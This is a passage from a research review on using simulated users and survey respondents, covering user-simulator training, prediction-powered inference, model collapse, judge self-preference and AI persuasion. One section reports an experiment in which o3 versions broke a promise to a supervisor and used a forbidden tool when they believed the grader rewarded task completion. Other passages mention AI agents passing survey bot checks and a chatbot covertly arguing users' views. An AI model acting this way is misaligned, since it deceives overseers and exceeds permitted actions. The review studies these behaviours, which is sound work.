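The quality term is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. The other terms reward the simulator for conveying everything the user wants, sounding like a real user and stopping at the right time. A separate program, the discriminator, scores naturalness by classifying users as real or simulated. Gul and colleagues retrained the discriminator every 25 steps, because the simulator had quickly learned to fool a fixed one by writing longer messages and taking fewer turns.

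A conversation counted as valid if it conveyed at least 80 percent of what the user wanted, ended properly, passed the quality check and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors.

| Who played the user | Information conveyed | Seemed human | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
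| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

UserLM-2.0 is a large improvement, but fooling one detector out of three is a lenient standard. A detector trained specifically to recognize UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average 9 percent chance of being real, compared with 96 percent for real ones. On complicated requests, where users wanted seven separate things, only 13 percent of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 82 percent of real ones. Because the model learned from ordinary chats, it may not work well as a simulated customer in τ-bench.

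### Training assistants with simulated users

Ordinary preference training rewards an assistant for one answer at a time, so a complete but mistaken answer can beat a useful question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead rewarded each reply according to how the conversation would probably continue. With h for the conversation so far, m for the reply and f for a simulated continuation, the value of a reply is

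$$V(m) = E_f[R(h, m, f)]$$

GPT-4o-mini played the user in the continuations. The reward R combined task success with an AI judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. In one example, a user asked for a program that splits a text file into words. The original model, Llama 3.1 8B, treated removing punctuation and common words as part of the task, while CollabLLM first asked what the user needed.

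Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with an assistant. Those who used CollabLLM spent 10.4 percent less time and were 17.6 percent more satisfied than those who used the original model. Some complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. The gains in math and coding are less certain, because Wu and colleagues measured them only with simulated users.

A later experiment shows that such training can also fail to help real people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant that differed only in the simulated user they trained with. One simulator was a model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model after training on WildChat users' messages. In a study, 283 people compared assistants side by side while working on a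 piece of writing.

The assistant trained with the prompted simulator beat the original in 50.6 percent of comparisons, which is no better than chance. Its score in conversations with that simulator had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, and its scores with other simulators had also risen, but these gains didn't carry over to people. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator beat the original in 58.1 percent of comparisons. In automated tests, its advantage over the other trained assistant was largest in creative writing, role-play and editing, with no clear difference in math or coding.

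Using a larger model for the WildChat simulator significantly improved the assistant, but using one for the prompted simulator did not. Giving the prompted simulator real opening messages and varied personalities helped, but not enough to match the WildChat simulator.

CollabLLM's simulator was also a prompted assistant, so prompted simulators can be useful for training. The outcomes may have differed because CollabLLM's reward included a direct measure of success, such as similarity to a target document, while Suh and colleagues relied entirely on AI judges.

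Suh and colleagues also suggest testing an assistant with simulators it didn't train with, which is cheaper than a human study. The two assistants scored almost the same with the basic prompted simulator, at 88.5 and 88.7. With the WildChat simulator, the assistant trained on prompted users scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. The gap was only about five points when the unfamiliar simulator was another prompted model, so the test works best with a simulator that has learned from real users.

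## How can simulated and human data be combined validly?

Simulated answers can make a human study more precise without biasing it, as long as researchers measure the model's errors against answers from real people in the population they want to describe. So far, the gain in precision has usually been no greater than from adding about 15 percent more participants, and ordinary statistical predictions have often done as well as those from language models.

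### What each use can establish

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses of simulated participants. Researchers can treat the simulated answers as data, use them to decide which human study to run, or combine them with human answers and correct for the difference between the two.

Researchers who treat simulated answers as data usually show first that the model matches people on some tasks, then use it on related ones. Hullman and colleagues argue that this can't support confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance. For that, two conditions would have to hold. First, the study's materials, and others like them, must be absent from the model's training data, because otherwise its accuracy on the tested tasks may not carry over to new ones. Second, the model's errors must not change the estimand, the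 human quantity that the study sets out to estimate.

Small errors can violate the second condition if they differ between the groups a study compares. To rule this out, researchers would need the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace.

Exploratory use is less risky because the final conclusions come from a human study. A simulation can reveal a confusing question or help choose among possible designs. It may still be a poor filter, because simulations often produce significant effects where human studies found none. Hullman and colleagues note that this happened for up to 83 percent of the null human results in Cui and colleagues' replication project, depending on the model. Ranking the candidates by the size of their simulated effects may work better, since models distinguish strong effects from weak ones fairly well.

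### Prediction-powered inference

The third use needs a way to correct the model's errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method, based on one that survey statisticians already used. To estimate an average, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Have the model predict the answers of a large number of people, and average the predictions.
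2. Have it predict, in the same way, the answers of a smaller group who really did answer.
3. Calculate the model's average error in the smaller group.
4. Subtract this error from the average in step 1.

Let $\bar f_N$ be the average prediction for the N people who have only predictions, $\bar f_n$ the average prediction for the n people who answered, and $\bar y$ the average of their real answers. The estimate is then

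$$\hat\theta = \bar f_N - (\bar f_n - \bar y)$$

Suppose the model predicts 58 percent support for a policy among 10,000 people. Among 1,000 other people who answered the survey question, it predicts 57 percent, but 50 percent said they support the policy. Subtracting this 7-point error from 58 percent gives a corrected estimate of 51 percent.

The same calculation can start from the human result. Among the 1,000 respondents, support was 50 percent. The model predicted 57 percent for this group and 58 percent for the larger one, which suggests that the respondents happened to include slightly fewer supporters, so the estimate rises by one point to 51 percent. The predictions therefore only adjust for chance differences in who answered, and the model's tendency to overestimate support cancels out.

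This adjustment can do harm if the predictions are poor. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), adapts to their quality by giving them a weight, λ:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y - \lambda\,(\bar f_n - \bar f_N)$$

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the predictions. The best weight is

$$\lambda^* = r\,\frac{s}{s_f}\,\frac{N}{n+N}$$

where r is the correlation between predictions and answers across people, and s and $s_f$ are the standard deviations of the answers and the predictions. With this weight, the variance of the estimate is

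$$\frac{s^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{r^2 N}{n+N}\right)$$

Without predictions it would be s²/n. The table shows how many extra human participants the predictions are worth in a study with 1,000.

| Correlation | 1,000 predictions | 10,000 predictions | Unlimited predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 38 | 42 |
| 0.4 | 87 | 170 | 190 |
| 0.6 | 220 | 490 | 560 |

The digital twins in the Columbia study achieved a correlation of about 0.2, so even an unlimited number of such twins would add the equivalent of only 42 people. If predictions with this correlation vary as much as the real answers, the best weight for them is about 0.2. Giving them full weight would make the study only as precise as one with 625 people and no predictions.

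### Model labels and experiments

Design-based supervised learning, developed by Egami and colleagues, applies a similar correction to texts that a model has labeled. The researcher chooses texts at random for people to label as well, and records each text's probability of being chosen. With $f(x_i)$ for the model's label of text i, $y_i$ for a person's label, $\pi_i$ for this probability, and $R_i$ equal to 1 if a person labeled the text and 0 otherwise, the estimated average is

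$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(x_i) - \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\bigl(f(x_i) - y_i\bigr)\right]$$

In the earlier example, a model wrongly labeled 100 of 1,000 Conservative sentences as right-wing, which raised the apparent right-wing share from 30 to 40 percent. If experts check 200 random sentences, they will find about 20 of these errors. Each sentence had a one-in-five chance of being checked, so each error found counts as five, and the correction removes about 100 sentences from the right-wing count. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 3 using only the experts' 200 labels.

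Without such a correction, even accurate labels can produce misleading results. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which labels with 90 percent accuracy gave a regression estimate that was off by about 30 percent. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) propose treating human participants in experiments as the gold standard and a model's predictions as "potentially informative observations". They used prediction-powered inference to combine 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. Hullman and colleagues report that the combined estimates were at most as precise as estimates from 11,275 human decisions alone. By the variance formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between predicted and human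 decisions.

Researchers can also use the formula to divide a budget between human answers and predictions. If a human answer costs $5 and a prediction costs 1 cent, $5,000 buys either 1,000 human answers, or 978 human answers with predictions for the same people and 10,000 additional predictions. With a correlation of 0.35, the second option is as precise as a study of about 1,100 people without predictions. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* develops estimators for randomized experiments that remain unbiased even in small samples, and software for planning such budgets.

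Other methods correct the simulated answers themselves. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, ask the model the same question several times and train a second, smaller model to predict the person's real answer from all the replies. This reduced the error in predicting individuals' answers in *Twin-2K-500* by 24 percent. Unlike prediction-powered inference, however, this correction doesn't provide a valid confidence interval for a population.

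### Why good averages saved little

Digital twins often reproduce the average result of an experiment, which suggests they could replace some of its participants. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* tests whether a study with fewer people and some twins can match the precision of the full human study without losing validity. Statistical substitutability is the extent to which twins can replace people in this way for a particular estimand.

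In an experiment, the correction depends on the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers within each condition. Suppose a message raises average support from 40 to 50, and the twins reproduce both averages exactly. Shuffling the twins' answers among the people in each condition would leave both averages unchanged. But the shuffled answers would contain no information about whether the people who happened to take part were unusually supportive, which the correction needs.

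The researchers reconstructed 12 behavioral studies from *Twin-2K-500*. One compared choices described as gains with the same choices described as losses. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in their twins, a fairly good match, but the correlation between people's responses and their twins' within conditions was 0.003. Across the 12 studies, the median correlation was 0.028, and the highest, 0.26, came from a study in which the twins' average effect had the wrong sign.

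They then imagined that a study had recruited only 90 percent of its planned participants. For twins to make up the missing precision, 1 − r² must be less than 0.9, which requires a correlation above about 0.32. None of the 12 studies reached this, and the twins did not make up the shortfall in any of the 500 simulated attempts for each study.

Perhaps the twins' data wasn't relevant enough to these tasks. The researchers therefore added a 2020 study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other party views them, since a person's party should help predict their answers. Both sides overestimate the other's hostility. The table compares older and newer models on four measures of this overestimation, which ranged from about 24 to 38 points in people.

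| Models | Average error of the predicted gap | Correlation within groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini → GPT-5.4 | 44.8 → 23.3 points | 0.19 → 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 → 69.4 | 0.02 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B → Qwen3.8-27B | 18.0 → 15.8 | 0.20 → 0.19 |

GPT-5.4 had about half the average error of its predecessor, but using its predictions would help only about as much as surveying 52 extra people for every 1,000 surveyed, up from 37. The human answers can already correct an average error, so removing it in advance helps very little. Richer descriptions of the respondents didn't reliably help either.

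### Where the savings were real

Predictions are more useful when the available information is closely related to the answer. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) combined two US surveys with census data on more than three million people, which included age, income and occupation but not the survey answers. Statistical models trained on earlier surveys added the equivalent of 12 percent more respondents for the average health question and 7.5 percent for the average opinion question. For self-rated health, the gain was about a third. The best language models added less than 3 percent on average, perhaps partly because the paper's formula gives predictions full weight.

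Language models may be more useful for new questions, which have no earlier answers to train on. GPT-5-mini's predictions of self-rated health correlated at 0.44 with the real answers, about the same as those of a statistical model trained on nearly 1,000 people.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions in two field experiments that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination. In Sweden, models fine-tuned on a pilot sample made the estimates up to 15 percent more efficient, equivalent to adding about 250 participants to the sample of 1,657. The gains were close to what the variance formula predicts. But a logistic regression using four questions about attitudes to vaccines did almost as well.

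The pilot also contained about 1,657 people. Adding them to the main sample would have doubled it, so fine-tuning on them was a poor use of their answers. GPT-4o needed no pilot and still gained 6 to 11 percent, although its predicted vaccination rates were wrong by 10 to 16 points. It ranked people usefully, and the correction removed the rest of the error. Most of the fine-tuned models' gain disappeared when Batistoni and colleagues replaced each predicted probability with a random yes or no drawn from it, so researchers who plan to correct their results should keep the probabilities.

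In Ghana, the predictions produced no detectable gain. Whole villages tended to accept or refuse vaccination, and the participants' demographics didn't predict which villages would accept it. The experiment had human outcomes from 45 entire villages. Spreading the same number of people across nearly all the villages instead would have improved precision as much as 2.7 times as many participants, far more than any model did.

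Simulation can save more when a survey includes very few people from a group. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, express a simulator's accuracy as the number of random respondents whose average would be equally accurate. If $\bar x$ is the result from n people and c is the prediction of a simulator worth m people, the best combination is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{n\bar x + m c}{n + m}$$

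The 16 simulators tested were as informative as 6 to 23 people on older surveys and 7 to 49 on new polls. A simulator as informative as 23 people more than doubles the effective size of a sample of 20 but adds only about 2 percent to a sample of 1,000.

For groups such as young voters, Claude Fable 5.2's predictions were as informative as surveying 27 members of the group. This rose to 163 when Bang and colleagues put the survey's real overall result in the prompt, because the model made similar errors for the group and for the whole population. If it predicts 60 percent support overall and 70 percent among young voters, and real overall support is 50 percent, then subtracting the same 10 points gives a better guess of 60 percent for young voters. The finding held in two later polls, but it comes from one US pollster around an election.

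Unlike prediction-powered inference, this average keeps part of the simulator's bias. It works well over many similar questions but can be badly wrong on a particular one. The worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best simulator's squared error.

### What the correction assumes

Prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about how accurate the model is, but it does assume that the people who answered come from the same population as the people with predictions only. Suppose the population is half young and half old, and the researcher surveys only young people:

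| | Real support | Predicted support |
|---|---|---|
| Young people | 60% | 70% |
| Old people | 40% | 35% |
| Everyone | 50% | 52.5% |

The model overestimates support by 10 points among the people surveyed, so the corrected estimate for everyone is 42.5 percent, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected prediction. Surveying more young people would make this estimate look more certain without making it more accurate.

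If researchers know each person's chance of being included, they can weight the answers to match the population. Weights based on age won't help if the sample contains no old people, or if the old people who answer differ from those who don't. Predictions can't correct for this kind of nonresponse unless researchers have other information about the missing people.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* shows another danger of moving a correction between populations. The researchers estimated the models' errors on participants in the study of partisan beliefs and applied the correction to people in *Twin-2K-500*, who had never answered those questions. When they estimated the weight λ from 115 human answers, the corrected result was less precise than the result from human data alone for all six models. Any error in the weight is multiplied by the difference between the two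 groups' average predictions, which can be large when the populations differ. The researchers also couldn't check whether the corrected results were right, because they had no human answers to those questions from the second population.

The model must also be independent of the answers used to correct it. If researchers fine-tune a model on 500 answers and then measure its errors on the same 500, the errors will look too small, and the correction will leave some bias. They can avoid this by training on one part of the data and measuring errors on another.

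Finally, the method needs enough human answers to estimate the model's errors reliably. In one condition of the Ghanaian experiment, only 3 of the 81 people with known outcomes were vaccinated, too few for a stable correction. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives no universal minimum, because the number depends on the response rate, how much answers vary and which subgroup is being studied. Hullman and colleagues point out that once researchers have enough human answers to measure the model's errors, those answers alone may already give a precise enough estimate.

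## What happens when models learn from simulated preferences?

A model that learns from simulated preferences picks up some of the errors of the model that simulated them. If each new model supplies the preferences for the next one, the errors can accumulate. Fresh human answers in every round limit the total error, but that limit can be many times larger than the error from a single round.

The loop has four steps: a model predicts what people prefer, another model learns from the predictions, people use that second model, and their later answers become new data. Researchers have tested parts of the loop in separate experiments, often with small or old models. None of the studies below tests the whole loop, so the idea that it gradually changes what people want is still conjecture.

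### A toy model of the loop

The following arithmetic is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose developers want to know how highly people rate long answers. In each round, a share a of the labels comes from the newest model and the rest from people. The model's labels repeat its current error, $e_t$, and add a new bias of b points in the same direction. If the human labels are right on average, the next model's error is

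$$e_{t+1} = a(e_t + b)$$

and it stops changing when it reaches

$$e^* = \frac{ab}{1-a}$$

With a bias of 2 points per round, the errors are:

| Share of simulated labels | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 points | 2.0 points | 2 points |
| 90% | 1.8 | 11.7 | 18 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 20.0 | grows without limit |

The errors accumulate only because each model learns from its predecessor's labels. If one judge with a fixed bias of 2 points supplied the simulated labels in every round, the error would never exceed ab, or 1.8 points when 90 percent of the labels are simulated. The errors would also partly cancel out if the direction of the bias varied randomly from round to round.

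### Judges that favor related models

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above others that people consider equally good. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 by having them summarize news articles and then compare their own summaries with those of people and the other models. The models tended to prefer their own. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from the others 73.5 percent of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, the versions that recognized them more accurately also favored them more.

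This correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the favoritism. Panickssery and colleagues tested this more directly by swapping the labels that named each summary's source. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then switched to the summaries falsely labeled as their own, but only for one of two collections of articles. The models are also old. Llama 2 reversed 89 percent of its choices when the summaries changed places, so its preferences depended mostly on position.

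A judge may also favor its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates these cases from ones in which the judge's own answer was objectively worse, and finds that much of the self-preference in capable models is justified. Harmful self-preference, where the judge favors its own worse answer, appears mainly on tasks the judge can't do well. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but when they do make one, they favor their own answer more strongly. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduces this bias.

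Favoritism can also extend to other models that learned from the judge's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained "student" models on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another. For teachers A and B, with $W_{AB}$ for the share of comparisons that A's student wins when B is the judge, the leakage score is

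$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{AA} - \bar W_A}{\bar W_A} + \frac{W_{BB} - \bar W_B}{\bar W_B}\right)$$

where $\bar W_A$ is the average of $W_{AA}$ and $W_{AB}$, and $\bar W_B$ is the same for B's student. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6 percent with Mistral 7B as the student. If the students were equally good and the judges equally biased, this would mean that each student won 62 percent of the time when its own teacher judged and 38 percent when the other teacher did.

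The score fell as the judge and the source of the training data became less closely related:

| Source of the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the judge's family, same series | 8.9% |
| A model from the judge's family, different series | 2.8% |

The second row matters most for the loop because the bias lost little strength after passing through an intermediate model. The judges favored their students' answers even though they could not recognize them better than chance. Style seems to explain part of the bias. In a variant of the test, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic features cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 percent.

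These students imitated complete answers. When Li and colleagues instead trained students on the teachers' choices between two answers, leakage was 5.2 percent. Students therefore picked up much less of the bias from simulated preferences than from simulated answers, at least in one round of training.

The score can't detect a bias that both judges share, because it compares them with each other and not with people. It was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, which could mean that neither judge was biased or that both had the same bias. Different models often give similar answers, so a shared bias is plausible, and using an unrelated judge wouldn't reveal it.

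### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to pursue a high score instead of what the score is supposed to measure. The two are hard to tell apart, because a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers' wishes behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader:

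1. They trained one copy of a model on invented memos, articles and other documents, which stated that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish.
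4. They compared how often each copy broke its promise.

The models were early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training. The early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. More reinforcement learning had apparently made the model's honesty depend more on what it thought would score well.

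Højmark and colleagues checked whether the late version had absorbed the documents better, along with other explanations, and found none that accounted for the change. The trend also appeared in a test about falsifying reports and, on average, in 14 tests of coding style, though it was weak or uncertain in some of them.

The grader in these documents was an automatic code grader, not a simulated human rater, so this is only indirect evidence about simulated preferences. But if a model learned to follow a reward model in the same way, it would follow the reward model's mistakes about what people like. This would add to the over-optimization that AlpacaFarm reproduced, and a test using the same reward model would not detect it.

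### Model collapse

Repeated training on synthetic data can also lose information. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which each generation's output pollutes the next one's training data. Rare content disappears first. Later, the models' output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

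Rare opinions can disappear by chance alone. If 1 percent of people hold an opinion, there is a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that a training set of 100 answers includes nobody who holds it. A model that copies the set perfectly will then never express that opinion, and neither will any later model trained only on its predecessor's output. Limits in what a model can represent and flaws in its training add further errors.

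Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on real articles, then trained each later generation on text generated by the previous one. The models got worse, producing more text to which the first model assigned a high probability and some that it would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each generation, the models degraded only slightly.

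Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues object in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't normally throw away old data. They analyzed a simple linear model in which each generation adds some error. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first generation's.

| Training data | Error added by generation i | Total after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic data only | 1 | 100 |
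| Newest synthetic data only, in growing amounts | 1/i | 5.2 |
| Original data and all synthetic data so far | at most 1/i² | at most 1.6 |

In the last row, the newest data is a shrinking part of the total, so each generation's mistakes matter less. The sum stays below about 1.64, however many generations follow. In experiments with small language models, error rose when synthetic data replaced the old data but not when it accumulated alongside it, as the theory predicted.

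A bounded error can still hurt minorities. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with face-generating models, accumulating data preserved major differences such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. By analogy, a model might preserve the difference between two political parties but lose an unusual view within one of them.

Keeping real data in the training set may not fully protect a model. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained on real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. By contrast, *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches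 zero. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast.

This dispute is partly about the definition of model collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser's team disagreed because it had stopped rising. In the toy model, an error that settles at 18 points would likewise count as collapse for the first team but not for Gerstgrasser's. Under either definition, an 18-point error is too large for someone who wants to know what people prefer.

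### When people or judges select the data

Developers usually train only on the model-written answers that people or AI judges prefer. This selection can reduce variety even if people make every choice honestly.

Suppose a model writes long and short answers equally often. Sixty percent of people always pick a long answer over a short one, and the rest always pick the short one. In each round, the model writes two answers to each question, a random person picks one, and the next model learns from the picks. Long answers will make up 89 percent of the output after ten rounds and 99 percent after twenty. If an AI judge replaces the people and always picks the answer the majority prefers, long answers will pass 99 percent after only three rounds.

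The minority who prefer short answers do much better if people can choose among four answers, because they find a short one more often. The share of long answers then settles at about 68 percent. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) supports the general idea that repeated selection by one preference narrows a model's output, while selection by several preferences need not. A judge that predicts a single verdict for everyone is therefore risky even when it predicts the majority's verdict correctly.

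The effects of selection are less predictable when several models learn from one another. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, prove that two such models stabilize if each round contains enough real data. But increasing the share of human-selected data for one model can eventually make its output, or the other model's, match its users' preferences less closely. This happens because the selected data also changes the other model, whose output the first model then learns from. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that collapse depends on whether a model receives data from an unstable source. A model can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing if its source is stable, like the fixed judge in the toy model.

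Errors don't have to grow by a constant amount each round, either. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that repeatedly training a model on model-generated data usually left a trait unchanged or weakened it. When the trait did grow, the text usually deteriorated, which would alert developers. The exception was continual training on preferences that kept rewarding the trait, where the trait grew while an AI judge still rated the text as fairly coherent, although the sentences became shorter. So the toy model's constant bias looks too pessimistic for ordinary retraining, but more plausible for an assistant that developers keep updating on biased feedback.

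### Human data that comes from AI

All of these remedies need real human data, and some of what researchers collect as human data now comes from AI. An annotator paid per label can paste each item into a chatbot. Westwood showed in 2025 that AI agents can pass the checks that surveys use to catch fake respondents.

The risk depends on how researchers recruit people. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, Courtney Kennedy compares the incentives for cheating. Anyone can join an opt-in panel, often under several names. Someone with five AI accounts that each complete 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey could earn $30,000 a month. Pew selects home addresses at random and invites the people who live there. Each person has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month, for an average of $11 per survey, so a cheat would earn about $22 a month. A few of Pew's respondents may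 still use AI, but nobody can do so on a large scale.

Pew runs the kind of panel that does well in this comparison, but its argument about incentives is convincing. Dimock (2026) adds in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that fake respondents, both bots and people, have become harder to remove and particularly affect estimates for Hispanic and young adults. Researchers who use opt-in answers to correct a simulation may therefore have the least reliable human data for some of the same groups that models simulate badly.

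In the toy model, hidden AI answers increase the share of simulated labels. If a fraction f of the supposedly human labels comes from similar models, the true share is

$$a' = a + (1-a)f$$

Suppose developers believe that 90 percent of their labels are simulated, but a fifth of the labels they think are human are simulated too. The true share is then 92 percent, and the model's error settles at 23 points instead of 18. Comparing the model with the supposedly human labels would understate its error, because some of those labels contain the same bias.

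### Do people move toward the model?

AI can change people's opinions when it is used to persuade them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found, in experiments with 19,145 participants, that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. One reason may be that people see little point in arguing with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people argued back less, and changed their minds more, if they believed their conversation partner was an AI.

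But a bias that a model picked up in training would reach people during ordinary use, not in a debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied something closer to this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, which 3,160 people used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, it covertly argued against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other users had a normal chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

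| | Covert, eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on a scale of three questions | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |

The estimated change was 1 point, but the true effect could be anywhere from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The effect on the three-question scale was statistically significant but tiny.

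The covert chatbot's main problem was that it had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject. Even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users with more suitable conversations encountered over twice as many arguments but didn't change their views more. Passing remarks seem to be much less persuasive than a sustained discussion.

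This is good evidence against a rapid shift in political opinions, at least for a single issue over eight weeks. It is weaker evidence about tastes that every conversation can affect. A chatbot that favors long, polite answers will keep giving them, and users may come to expect them without being persuaded of anything. Writing may also change more easily than opinions. Anyone who accepts a model's suggested wording adds text with its habits to future training data, even if they disagree with its views. Schaeffer and colleagues consider catastrophic model collapse a less realistic concern than the loss of diversity already happening.

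The toy model shows why even a small human response would matter. Suppose people close a fraction c of the gap between their own taste and the model's in each round. The human labels no longer pull the model back to a fixed point, because people's taste is moving too. It eventually drifts by

$$\frac{c\,ab}{1-a+c}$$

points per round, without limit. With 90 percent simulated labels, a bias of 2 points and people closing 1 percent of the gap, their taste moves by about 15 points in 100 rounds. With 50 percent simulated labels, it moves by about 2.

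None of these experiments measures c, and it may be zero for many tastes and opinions. If it isn't, the usual test of a simulation would miss the drift. In the example with 90 percent simulated labels, the model ends up 31 points from people's original taste but 16 from their current taste, closer than the 18 points it would be if their taste hadn't changed. To detect the change, researchers would need human answers from before the loop began, or from people who rarely use the models.

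## May simulated people replace participants and stakeholders?

Simulated people can reasonably replace participants in pilot studies and other early work, where researchers will catch the mistakes in a later human study. They can't replace people whose role is to give consent, share in a decision or hold someone to account, however accurate the simulation becomes.

Arguments about replacement often mix the question of whether simulations are accurate enough with the question of whether even accurate simulations should replace people. To separate the two, suppose a perfect simulator could predict exactly how any person or group would answer any question. Objections based on today's errors would no longer apply, and any that remained would be objections to replacement itself.

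### The case for simulated participants

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 13 papers and three commercial products that proposed or tested replacing human participants. Fourteen of the 16 mentioned speed or scale, eight lower costs, eight more diverse data, and six protecting people from harm. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) was fairly cautious, suggesting that models may be most useful for particular topics, tasks, samples and stages of research.

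Simulated participants are easiest to justify in pilot studies. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), considers it less risky to use them to check a questionnaire for faults than to fill in missing answers, and riskiest of all to use them instead of human respondents.

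Simulation also allows experiments that would harm people, such as Milgram's study of obedience. But if researchers can't run an experiment on people, they can't check the simulated result against a human one. They can only test parts of it in smaller, harmless studies. A perfect simulator wouldn't need this check, but it might be humanlike enough to have a mind of its own, in which case the experiment might harm the simulated participant. Accurate answers alone wouldn't show that it had been harmed, because a program can predict distress without feeling it.

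An essay from Harvard's Ash Center describes asking a model about one hard-to-reach group, married men of retirement age in rural Illinois who have no college degree and lost a job in the last recession. An ordinary poll might include one or two such men, or none. The model will give a plausible answer, but Rothschild and colleagues suspect that simulations are less accurate for the populations that cost the most to reach. If they are right, simulations save the most money on the groups they represent least reliably.

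Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, consider simulations ready for pilot and exploratory studies. They estimate that the simulated data for most experiments would have cost only tens of dollars in 2024. Wider use, they argue, depends on solving five problems:

- Diversity: simulated answers vary too little, as in the 11–20 game.
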